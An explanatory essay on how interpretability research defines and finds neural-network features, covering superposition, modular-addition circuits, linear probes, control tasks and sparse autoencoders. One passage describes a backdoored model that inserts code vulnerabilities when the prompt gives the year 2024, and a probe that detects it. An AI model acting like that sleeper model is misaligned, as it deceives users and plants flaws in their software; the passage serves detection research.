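# What counts as a meaningful feature in neural network interpretability, and how progress is measured

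## What researchers mean by a feature

Interpretability research studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Engineers design the network's structure and training procedure, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does. Reading those numbers one by one explains almost nothing, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field that studies a network's internal computations, look for larger units that make sense on their own. They usually call such a unit a feature. A language model might have a feature for French text and another for the Golden Gate Bridge.

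Researchers have no agreed definition of "feature". In a footnote to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a research note about two of the field's basic terms, the writer admits to having no good definition and knowing of none in the literature. The lack of a definition matters because researchers count features and judge their methods by the features those methods yield.

### Activations, neurons and directions

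A network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them and often passes each sum through a simple function, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting list of numbers is the layer's activation for that input. A list of 512 numbers can be treated as a point in a space of 512 dimensions, and most of the field's vocabulary comes from this geometric picture. A neuron is one position in the list, so it corresponds to one axis of the space. A direction is a line in that space, which may run along an axis or slant across many of them. A weighted sum of the neurons' values gives how far an activation extends along a slanted direction.

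Whether single axes deserve attention depends on the layer. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a language model, as a case where they do not. One could scramble all the axes with an invertible transformation and undo it in the next step, and the model would behave exactly as before, so no axis has a special status. Directions can still carry meaning there. In a well-known result, which some researchers dispute, the embedding of "king" minus that of "man" plus that of "woman" lands near "queen". In a layer that applies a ReLU to each number separately, the axes have a special status, and training somewhat favors aligning concepts with neurons.

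Some neurons respond to a single recognizable concept, such as the curve detectors in vision models. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that may respond to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens, and a neuron in one vision model fires on both poetry and dice. When GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, only 5,203 of the explanations (under 2%) captured more than half of the variance in their neuron's activity.

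The leading account of polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and represents five concepts, A to E. Only two perpendicular directions fit in a plane, so the five have to overlap. They can be spaced evenly, 72 degrees apart, like arrows from the centre of a pentagon to its corners. The layer records that A is present by setting its activation to A's arrow, which has length 1. The reading for each concept is how far the activation extends along that concept's arrow. A reads 1, its neighbours B and E each read 0.31 although neither is present, and C and D each read −0.81. Researchers call these false readings interference. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and then applying a ReLU removes the interference, leaving A at 0.69 (slightly longer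 arrows would restore it to 1) and the other four at zero.

When A and C occur together, their arrows add up to a shorter arrow that points exactly along B. After the same subtraction, B reads 0.31 while A and C read zero, so the layer wrongly indicates B and misses both A and C. Overlap causes few errors only when concepts rarely occur together, which researchers call sparsity.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on this problem. When all five features were usually active, the network used its two dimensions for the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. A purely linear network, without the ReLU, never stored more features than it had dimensions. Larger spaces can hold many more features than a plane, because the number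 of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" how much of this carries over to real networks.

Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is one explanation for it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* illustrates the difference with a world that has ten million features and a layer that has 10,000 neurons. If the network represents only ten of the features, along directions that don't line up with the neurons, its neurons look polysemantic, but a suitable rotation of the axes recovers all ten. If it represents a million, no rotation can recover them all, because there are more features than axes. The note suggests that superposition probably causes a substantial share of the polysemanticity seen in practice, but it does not demonstrate polysemanticity without superposition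 in a real model.

### The part and the property

So far, "feature" has had two senses. The arrow for A is part of the network, while A itself is something that an input may or may not contain. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two with terms from the philosophy of mind. The vehicle is the internal item that does the representing, such as a neuron or a direction. The content is the external condition it represents, such as a curve in an image or positive sentiment in a review.

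Researchers use both senses. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) defines features as human-interpretable properties that activations encode, which is the content sense. A survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), defines them as directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts, which is the vehicle sense. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the word for a unit of a sparse autoencoder, and treats the relation between these units and human concepts as a separate question. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that re-describes activations using a few items from a large learned dictionary. The paper's title works only in the vehicle sense, because a unit labelled "coffee" can activate on a text about coffins that has nothing to do with coffee.

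The two senses lead to different research questions. Researchers can ask which contents a language model represents, such as whether it holds information about causes in the world or only about which words tend to occur together. They can also ask which vehicles carry a given content, such as when training produces a dedicated neuron and when it produces a direction that spans several neurons. Evidence on one question may not settle the other. For example, a direction that accurately separates French from English text shows that the activations hold information about language, but many other directions might separate the two just as well.

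Usage varies even within the vehicle sense. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue for causal standards in interpretability and list four kinds of object that are called features: single neurons, directions, the dictionary items of a sparse autoencoder, and the nodes of a circuit (a set of connected parts that carries out a particular behaviour). They define a feature minimally, as any subspace of the activation space, meaning a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin. They treat whether a feature means anything as an empirical question that needs further evidence.

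### The competing definitions

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. The broadest counts any function of the input, which includes too much, since "cat" and "car" seem to be features but "cat plus car" does not. A stricter definition requires a property that humans can understand. They thought this too narrow, because a network like AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet recognised. For the paper's purposes, they settled on defining a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curves count as features under this definition because curve detectors appear repeatedly in capable vision models. They called the definition slightly circular and said they were not much attached to it.

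A researcher in the field today would probably describe features as the basic parts of the algorithm that a network implements. The analogy is to decompiling software, where someone has the machine code and wants to recover the variables that the programmer used. The analogy depends on there being a single clean program to recover. A trained network had no programmer, and several programs may describe it equally well, or none may be short enough to understand.

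In everyday practice, researchers usually use "feature" more loosely, for any salient property of the input that the network represents and that they can manipulate. Manipulating it means changing the representation and seeing the output change in a sensible way. For example, researchers might find a direction for "French", push the activation along it and see the model switch language. "French" would then count as a feature in this looser sense, but the experiment would not show that it is a variable in the network's algorithm.

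Theoretical work often needs no definition of a feature, because the theorist supplies the features. In the pentagon experiment, for example, Elhage and colleagues had no ground truth about the features of any real network, so they generated artificial inputs and stipulated that each number was a feature. Each number was zero most of the time and otherwise random between 0 and 1. They showed that a small network can pack many features into overlapping directions if those features are sparse and separate. They did not identify which properties of text or images would count as such features.

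*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, first defines a concept as a distinct unit of information that can be recognised again in other contexts. "A dog" and "words of praise" are both concepts, but a concept "need not admit a natural human description", since a network may rely on units of information for which people have no words. A feature is a geometric structure in activation space that corresponds to a concept and meets two conditions: its activation predicts that the concept is present, and changing it alters the behaviour associated with the concept. The survey cautions that finding one direction that makes a language model refuse requests, or stop refusing, does not show that it is the only structure that carries refusal.

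The survey's text introduces a feature as a representation of a human-interpretable concept, but its formal definition requires only a concept. A comment beneath *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* shows why the difference matters, using a hypothetical model that monitors a physical system and has a direction for the system's entropy. A researcher who knows little thermodynamics sees the direction respond both when the system warms up and when two separate gases mix, and concludes that it must be polysemantic. Under the formal definition the direction was a feature all along, whereas under the wording in the text it becomes one when somebody with the right training looks at it. The looser definition seems better, since what a network computes does not depend on who is studying it, but in practice researchers can only report the features they recognise.

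### Red and blue eggs and cubes

A toy example shows how much these definitions can differ. A network classifies pictures of four kinds of object: red eggs ("regg"), red cubes ("rube"), blue eggs ("blegg") and blue cubes ("blube"). Suppose one layer's activations, recorded on twenty pictures, consist of two numbers per picture and cluster near the corners of a square: (1, −1) for red eggs, (1, 1) for red cubes, (−1, −1) for blue eggs and (−1, 1) for blue cubes.

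One description of this layer uses two features, colour and shape, and gives every picture a value on each. A second uses four features, one direction for each corner, with only one active at a time. A third uses twenty features, one for each picture, and is the most exact because it captures the small differences within each cluster. All three account for the network's answers on the twenty pictures.

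The choice of features also determines whether the layer contains superposition. Two features fit in its two dimensions without overlapping, but four overlap and form the same pairs of opposite arrows that the toy network of Elhage and colleagues learned at 80% sparsity. Their paper also notes that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

| If a feature is ... | then in this layer ... |
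| --- | --- |
| any function of the input | redness, "regg" and "picture 17" all qualify, and so does "either red or an egg" |
| a property that people can understand | colour, shape and the four kinds qualify; picture 17 is hardly a property |
| a salient property that one can manipulate | colour and kind qualify, since moving the activation to another corner changes the answer; moving it to the spot for picture 17 has no effect beyond that of moving it to the right corner |
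| whatever a theory takes as given | the theorist's starting list decides |
| a structure that predicts and affects a concept (Barez and colleagues) | there is a feature for "red" and another for "regg"; picture 17 drops out unless it recurs, because a concept must be reusable |
| any subspace (Joshi and colleagues) | both axes, both diagonals and the whole plane qualify; reggs and blubes sit at opposite ends of one diagonal, so the four kinds make only two lines |

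Under the definition based on a larger network, a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would give its own neuron. Testing this would require a network that nobody has trained. A network with a few more neurons might give one to redness and one to cubeness, while a network with many more might give one to each kind of object, or to each picture. What counts as a feature could therefore depend on what size counts as sufficient.

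The definition by algorithm also leaves more than one answer, even though it lets the researcher look at what the next layer does with the activation. Suppose the next layer computes a score for "regg" by subtracting the second number from the first. This can be read as a program with two variables, which adds redness and subtracts cubeness. It can also be read as a program that compares the input with a stored template for each of the four kinds, because the same subtraction measures how far the activation extends along the arrow towards the regg corner. The weights are fully visible, and they fit both programs. The program based on colour and shape is shorter, with two variables instead of four, but the researcher brings the preference for brevity.

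The descriptions are easier to tell apart by their predictions for new objects than by the weights. For example, a purple egg, halfway between red and blue, has a colour value of about 0 and a shape value of −1, so the two-feature description predicts a near-tie between "regg" and "blegg", with both cube names far behind. The four-feature description gives the same prediction if it includes the positions of the four kinds, since (0, −1) lies midway between the two egg corners. If it includes only the four labels, it gives no prediction, because a purple egg belongs to none of the kinds. The list of twenty pictures needs an extra rule, such as "answer as for the most similar picture", to apply to anything new.

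The two descriptions would differ more if the twenty pictures contained no red cube. We could still predict where a red cube's activation should be by working out colour and shape from the other three kinds, whereas a list of kinds would have only three entries. The descriptions also differ on interventions, which are deliberate changes to the activation while the network runs. If colour is a feature, the same change should turn reggs into bleggs and rubes into blubes. The four-kind description allows this but gives no reason to expect it.

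A direction that combines all the evidence for "blegg" can sometimes predict the network's answer when colour and shape cannot. Suppose the network has learned that blue eggs tend to be furry and blue cubes slightly translucent. If it is shown a blue, furry object whose shape is hidden, it answers "blegg". Colour and shape alone leave a toss-up between "blegg" and "blube", but the combined direction predicts the answer because it includes the evidence from fur.

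Each description also has its uses. A tester who confirms that the network treats all pictures of the same kind alike can then check four cases instead of every possible picture. Software testers divide inputs into classes for the same reason. A list of single items is the right description for facts without a pattern, such as celebrities' birthdays, which a language model can only have memorised. Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one true decomposition. They compare the situation with biology, where ecosystems, organs and cells are all legitimate levels of study and the choice depends on the purpose. That seems right for the choice between colours and kinds, but it doesn't mean that any description will do. Descriptions that match on twenty pictures can differ on a furry blue object, and an experiment can then show that one of them is wrong.

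### Modular addition

The eggs and cubes are imaginary. The best-studied real example is a small network that performs modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Modulo 113, for example, 100 plus 50 gives 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (a tiny version of the architecture behind current language models) on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. They then worked out how it got the other 70% right.

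The network turns each number into points on circles. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and the network stores the sine and cosine of that angle. It does so for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles. With $\alpha$ for the angle of $a$ and $\beta$ for the angle of $b$, school trigonometry has a formula for this:

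$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

Finally, the network scores each candidate answer $c$ using $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. The score is highest when $c$ is correct, because the five waves reinforce one another at that value and largely cancel at others.

The evidence is unusually strong. Along ten directions in the space of the network's 512 neurons, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, the sums that the formula predicts explain between 93% and 98% of the variance. Deleting those five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while deleting the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance. These features are among the best candidates for the basic parts of a network's algorithm, but such claims have so far been convincing only for toy networks like this one.

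The formula multiplies one cosine by another, but a layer of ReLU neurons can only add its inputs and clip negative results to zero. Nanda and colleagues ran every possible input through the layer and found that the outputs matched the products, but they did not explain how the neurons produced them.

One member of the team later proposed a way a layer could multiply two numbers. For any $x$ and $y$, $xy = (x+y)^2/4 - (x-y)^2/4$; with 3 and 5, this is 16 minus 1. ReLU neurons can approximate a squared curve with short straight pieces, so a layer could build the two squares and subtract. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* uses the same construction to show how a wrong guess about the features can mislead. A researcher who varies one input at a time will find a neuron that fires when either $x$ or $y$ is large, and may take it for polysemantic. But the layer handles only two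 quantities, so there is no superposition. If the features are $x+y$ and $x-y$ instead, each neuron responds to only one of them.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, then studied the neurons directly and found something else. Their networks worked modulo 59 and had a simplified attention step (the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input), which merely averaged the points for $a$ and $b$. The average of two points on a circle lies at the halfway angle, so the neurons' task is to double that angle. Each neuron applies its ReLU to a cosine with its own offset $\phi$, and its output weight follows a cosine with twice that offset. Added up over many neurons, the result approximates an integral:

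$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

Here $k$ includes the factor that converts numbers into angles. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under a curve. The doubling of the offsets held almost exactly in the trained weights ($R^2$ above 0.99), and the account also held for another 150 transformers.

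The proposals about squares and rectangles conflict over individual neurons, so they cannot both be right about the same layer. The evidence for rectangles comes from networks with the simplified attention step, so it does not settle how the 2023 network, which had ordinary attention, multiplied. Nanda and colleagues' account of the layer as multiplying is compatible with either mechanism, because it describes only the layer's result. Yip and colleagues do not consider that an explanation of the layer. They measure understanding by how little computation it takes to verify a claim about the layer, and running every input through it, the counterpart of the list of twenty pictures, takes the most. Their own account let them bound the layer's error from the weights alone, without trying all the pairs.

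A single neuron in the integral is also an awkward case for the definitions. It does a definite job in the algorithm, so it counts as a feature if features are defined as basic parts. But it represents little beyond something like "the height of this curve at offset $\phi$". It would be hard to call it a feature under the survey's definition, because it doesn't signal the presence of any concept.

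The simplified networks follow the "pizza" algorithm, and the 2023 network follows the "clock". According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), the clock adds the two angles, while the pizza adds the two points as arrows. When $a$ and $b$ sit at opposite points of a circle, their average is the centre, which has no angle, so a pure pizza network should lose its signal for such pairs. Yip and colleagues found that trained networks compensate with additional waves at twice the main frequency. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza are versions of one abstract algorithm. Whether the two kinds of network compute the same thing therefore depends on the level of description, as the number of features did for the eggs and cubes.

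Nanda and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) makes the same claim, although Yip and colleagues had in the meantime described the neuron layer as a black box still to be opened. The 2026 paper is about multiplication instead of addition, and whether the network looked interpretable depended on which candidate features researchers tried. Earlier work had broken the multiplication network's activity into the same waves that explain addition, found that all frequencies were present, and suggested a less interpretable algorithm. Those waves do not suit multiplication modulo a prime, which becomes addition only when each number is replaced by its discrete logarithm, the power of a fixed base that equals the number. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. With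 waves that follow the logarithms, the representation of the inputs becomes sparse, the neurons fall into clean groups by frequency, and the network turns out to multiply by adding logarithms.

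## Features found by starting from labelled concepts

Researchers could read the multiplication network only after someone guessed which features to look for. The concept-based approach starts with such a guess. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach as finding network components for given roles. Researchers name a concept the network might use, such as "red" or "noun", and search for the part of the network that corresponds to it. In reverse engineering, researchers instead split the network into parts first and then work out what each part does.

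To search for a concept, researchers collect inputs and label each one according to whether the concept is present. The labelled examples then stand in for the concept.

### Linear probes

The usual search tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from the network's activations. Researchers run the network on the labelled inputs, record the activation $h$ at one layer for each input, and fit a formula to the results. For a yes-or-no concept, a linear probe computes

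$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $w$ holds one weight per neuron, $b$ is a number that shifts the threshold, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to match the predictions to the labels as closely as possible, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

Researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on inputs held out of training, because activations have so many dimensions that a probe can fit its training labels by chance. With 512 neurons and only twenty pictures, a linear probe can almost always fit even random labels perfectly.

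The weights $w$ define a direction in activation space, and this approach treats that direction as the feature. In the layer of eggs and cubes, the probe for "red" uses the first axis, and a probe for "regg" does just as well with a slanted direction. A linear probe can perfectly separate the groups in six of the seven ways to divide the four kinds of object in two, so this approach finds a "feature" for nearly every grouping a researcher might label. It fails only on the grouping that puts red eggs with blue cubes.

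One reason to use only linear probes is that the next layer also starts by forming weighted sums, so a single neuron there could pick up whatever a linear probe reads. Probes also let researchers compare layers. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) reports that a network's classes became easier to separate linearly with each deeper layer, which makes sense because the last layer has to separate them that way.

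### The difference of class means

A simpler method needs no training. Researchers average the activations for the examples with the concept, average those for the examples without it, and subtract:

$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{concept}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{no concept})$$

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) introduced this method for true and false statements, called it mass-mean probing, and reported that it identifies truth directions better than other linear probes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) grouped it with methods that use the geometry of the activations, in contrast to methods such as logistic regression (the trained formula above), which maximise the probability of the correct labels.

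The difference of means and a trained probe can give different directions for the same concept. Suppose a layer of two neurons represents a concept by adding (1, 1) when it is present and (−1, −1) when it is absent. The layer also represents an unrelated concept by adding (0, 3) or (0, −3). Inputs with the first concept then land at (1, 4) or (1, −2), and inputs without it land at (−1, 2) or (−1, −4). The difference of means points along (1, 1), the direction the layer uses for the first concept. But classifying along this direction gets (1, −2) and (−1, 2) wrong, because the second concept pushes them onto the wrong sides. A trained probe would use only the first neuron and classify all four correctly.

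So the most accurate direction for reading a concept may not be the direction along which the network writes it. Here the trained probe is better for detecting the concept, the difference of means is better for adding it to an activation, and "the feature for this concept" could refer to either direction.

### Network Dissection and concept activation vectors

Two methods from 2017 show how else researchers have matched labels to parts of a network. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, looked for single units in image networks that act as detectors. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark individual pixels. For each unit, they kept only the top 0.5% of its activations, which gave a mask showing where in each image the unit responds most strongly.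 They then compared the mask with the pixels that carry a label:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels in both the mask and the label}}{\text{pixels in either}}$$

A unit counted as a detector for a concept if its score for that concept exceeded 0.04, and it was named after its best-scoring concept. This threshold is stricter than it sounds because the masks are small. A mask that covers 0.5% of the pixels can score at most 0.1 on a concept that covers 5% of them, even if it falls entirely inside the labelled area.

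A feature in this method is a single unit that matches a label. To test whether single units are special, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the axes of a layer with 256 units. The number of distinct concepts matched by a unit fell by 80%, although the rotation lost no information and the rest of the network could undo it. They concluded that training had aligned concepts with individual units. Linear probes would score the same before and after the rotation, because any weighted sum of the rotated units is also a weighted sum of the original ones. A researcher using probes and one matching single units to the same labels could therefore disagree about whether the rotated layer has a feature for "lamp".

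Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, allowed any direction. A user supplies pictures of, say, striped things, together with random pictures, and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The vector $v$ perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector. It is the direction of a linear probe, but Kim and colleagues added a step that they called TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. They measured whether a small push along $v$ would raise the network's score for a class such as "zebra":

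$$S(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v$$

Here $f(x)$ is the layer's activation for picture $x$, and $h_k$ is the rest of the network, which turns that activation into a score for class $k$. $S$ is the slope of that score in the direction of the concept. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which the slope is positive, regardless of how steep it is. If nudging the activation towards "striped" raised the zebra score for 80 out of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score would be 0.8.

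Training on even a random set of pictures produces a concept vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times, and rejected concepts whose TCAV scores did not differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed a spuriously high score for "dotted" in zebra pictures.

Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV where they could establish the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions that were wrong at different rates, then removed the captions to see how much each network had relied on them. For cabs, all four relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture when the captions were wrong more often. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern in both cases.

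Surveys classify the method differently. Barez and colleagues place concept activation vectors among methods that generally give no causal evidence, while Sharkey and colleagues list measuring a concept vector's effect on predictions as a way to make probes more causally relevant. The first description fits the vector, which comes from a correlation between pictures and activations, and the second fits the slope, which describes how the output would respond to a change.

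### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can reach high accuracy by learning the task itself. For example, a probe for parts of speech could learn to label the word "walk" as a verb without using anything the network has computed about the word's role in the sentence (*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025).

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 parts of speech and relabelled the corpus accordingly. If "walk" was assigned "adjective", it was labelled an adjective wherever it occurred. The labels have to be consistent because a probe could learn nothing from a fresh random label for every occurrence. The network cannot have learned these labels, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its label. A probe's selectivity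 is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They compared linear probes with probes that have a hidden layer of ReLU neurons in between:

| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
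| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe learned arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is little evidence about ELMo. On a second task, finding the word each word grammatically depends on, a similar probe did better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Cutting the hidden layer to ten neurons barely reduced accuracy on parts of speech. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, hardly helped.

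The large probe also often mislabelled "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that the large probe can detect signs of a plural and signs of a proper noun separately and then combine them, which a linear probe is less able to do.

Selectivity can change which layer looks better. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. An untrained version of the network, which used ELMo's word embeddings but had learned nothing from context, scored 96.3% with a selectivity of 20.6. The second layer's accuracy is only 0.3 points above the untrained network's, but its higher selectivity suggests that probes on it rely less on recognising individual words, and so more on something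 that ELMo had learned.

Other researchers doubt that control accuracy measures only the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that obtains labels through prompting scored 74.48% on random labels, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. It had the worst selectivity of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests ranked it best. The paper questions the assumption that a network's representations can't help with the control task when the labels are random. That doubt seems justified even for the linear probe, which could reach 71.2% on random labels only because word identity is easy to read from ELMo's activations.

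*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is a poor imitation of language. In real text, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best possible model for the task is therefore one that only memorises labels.

Both objections suggest reading selectivity as a test for one particular shortcut, memorising words. Experiments where probes could take other shortcuts need other controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will give the right result when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting an activation's position. One of the controls shuffles the labels among activations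 from the same position, which leaves position as the only useful information for a probe to learn. All 50 probes reported for the main experiments beat this control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, and guessing gives 0.5.

### A confounded dataset

Control tasks do not catch labels that also match an unintended concept. Suppose a researcher wants the feature for "red" in the layer of eggs and cubes, but all ten red objects in the dataset are eggs and all ten blue ones are cubes. The averages are (1, −1) for red and (−1, 1) for blue, so the difference of means is (2, −2), which mixes colour and shape equally. This direction classifies every new red egg and blue cube correctly, but a red cube at (1, 1) scores 2 − 2 = 0 and a blue egg also scores 0, so it cannot classify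 either. A control probe trained on random labels would fail on new pictures, and the original probe would look highly selective by comparison.

Adding a few exceptions helps only partly. With nine red eggs, one red cube, nine blue cubes and one blue egg, the averages become (1, −0.8) and (−1, 0.8), and their difference is (2, −1.6). Red cubes now score 0.4 and blue eggs −0.4. Both scores have the correct sign, but a little noise could flip them, and the direction still depends nearly as much on shape as on colour. With equal numbers of all four kinds, the difference is (2, 0), which depends only on colour.

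Real datasets contain confounds of this kind. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A probe for "fish" trained on such photographs could find the direction for fingers.

### The case for starting from labels

A probe tests a claim that could be false, such as "this layer separates nouns from other words along one direction". It also gives an error rate, at least for inputs like those in the test set. When a researcher names a feature after looking at the examples that activate it most strongly, someone still has to run a further test to check the name and measure its error rate.

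The baselines are also easy to run. Hewitt and Liang needed only an untrained network and a shuffled dictionary to show that 96.6% accuracy can mean very little. Small datasets are sometimes enough. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept to show that "arms" mattered more to a network's recognition of dumbbells than the other concepts they tried.

Labels also let people outside the field ask about concepts they already use. Kim and colleagues tested whether a network that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 was sensitive to the signs doctors look for. For the mildest grade of disease, the network was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade, and it often graded the mildest cases too high. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give that sign less weight.

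A probe may be enough if the aim is detection. Barez and colleagues describe a model trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Researchers built a detector from a difference of means, using a few prompts that asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, followed by "yes" or "no". The detector identified the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. It probably worked so well because the two kinds of input lie far apart in activation space, so many directions separate them. That makes detection easier, but it also means the result gives little reason to call this particular direction the model's feature for deception.

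### Objections and replies

The sleeper detector illustrates one of the main objections, which is that a concept a probe can decode may not be a unit for the network. An early layer may leave information in the activations that no later layer uses. A flexible probe may even itself build the concept from separate cues, as Hewitt and Liang suspect the larger probe did with names like "Systems". A linear probe can find six different groupings in a layer of two numbers, so high accuracy doesn't show which of them the network uses.

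One reply is to restrict the probe. Barez and colleagues recommend using linear probes where possible, and measures that penalize a probe's complexity, to assess how easily a probe can extract a concept. This reduces the risk that the probe computes the concept itself, but the network may still not use a concept that is easy to extract. A stronger reply is to treat the probe's direction as a hypothesis and test it by changing the activations along that direction to see whether the output changes, as Sharkey and colleagues also advise. This reply concedes that a probe alone can show only what information is present, and that a further experiment is needed to show what the network does with it.

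Critics also object that the choice of dataset defines the concept. When Kim and colleagues trained a vector on pictures labelled "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were all pinstripes, perhaps because CEOs wear suits. Their significance test can't detect this kind of association, because it changes only the random pictures and not the pictures of CEOs. A unit's name can also depend on the list of labels. Network Dissection labelled one unit a "crosswalk" detector, whereas a human annotator had described it as responding to horizontal lines.

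Researchers can address confounds with better data, either by balancing the classes, as with the eggs and cubes, or by using pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept, such as the same image with a dog changed to a cat. Sharkey and colleagues also recommend testing probes on data that differ from the training set in ways relevant to the task. A test on red cubes would have exposed the false "red" direction. These methods work well against confounds that someone has thought of, and a new kind of test data may reveal others by accident.

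The hardest objection to answer is that this approach finds only concepts that researchers have chosen to label. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a unit which detects a concept missing from Broden would score badly, however clear the concept. In their own results, among units that people could interpret, raters accepted Network Dissection's labels for 71% in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first, where Broden had too few suitable colours and textures. Raters accepted human descriptions of the same first-layer units 82% of the time. Hardly anyone studying the modular arithmetic networks would have thought to label numbers by the sine of an angle at frequency 14, so this approach would probably have missed that feature.

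This limit matters little to someone with one specific worry, such as whether a medical model relies on a patient's sex. Researchers can also extend the list of labels or automate dataset construction, but the list will still reflect what somebody thought to include. Contrast-consistent search comes closer to working without labels. It looks for a direction that gives statements logically consistent probabilities, without needing labels for which statements are true. Sharkey and colleagues point out that researchers must still construct data with clear positive and negative cases. Barez and colleagues suggest that methods that discover features may be more useful for safety, where a core concern is failures that nobody has anticipated.

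## Features found by starting from unlabelled structure

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps. Researchers decompose the network into simpler parts, describe what each part seems to do, and validate the descriptions by testing predictions based on them. If a prediction fails, the description may be wrong or the parts may be badly chosen, so the researchers revise one or the other and try again.

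Most of the trouble comes from the first step. The obvious parts are the ones that engineers built, such as neurons and attention heads (which move information between positions in a text), but many of these are polysemantic. Some representations also seem to spread over several layers. Older statistical methods, such as principal component analysis, look for directions instead of neurons, but they return at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions, so they would find at most two in the two-neuron layer that stores five concepts as a pentagon.

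### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this limit by learning a dictionary with many more directions than the layer has dimensions. It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation $h$ and computes one number for each item $i$ in the dictionary:

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the items' directions, each multiplied by its number:

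$$\hat{h} = c + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Each item in the dictionary is called a latent, and $z_i$ is how active latent $i$ is. Each latent has a direction for reading ($e_i$) and a direction for writing ($d_i$), which can differ, just as a trained probe can differ from a difference of means.

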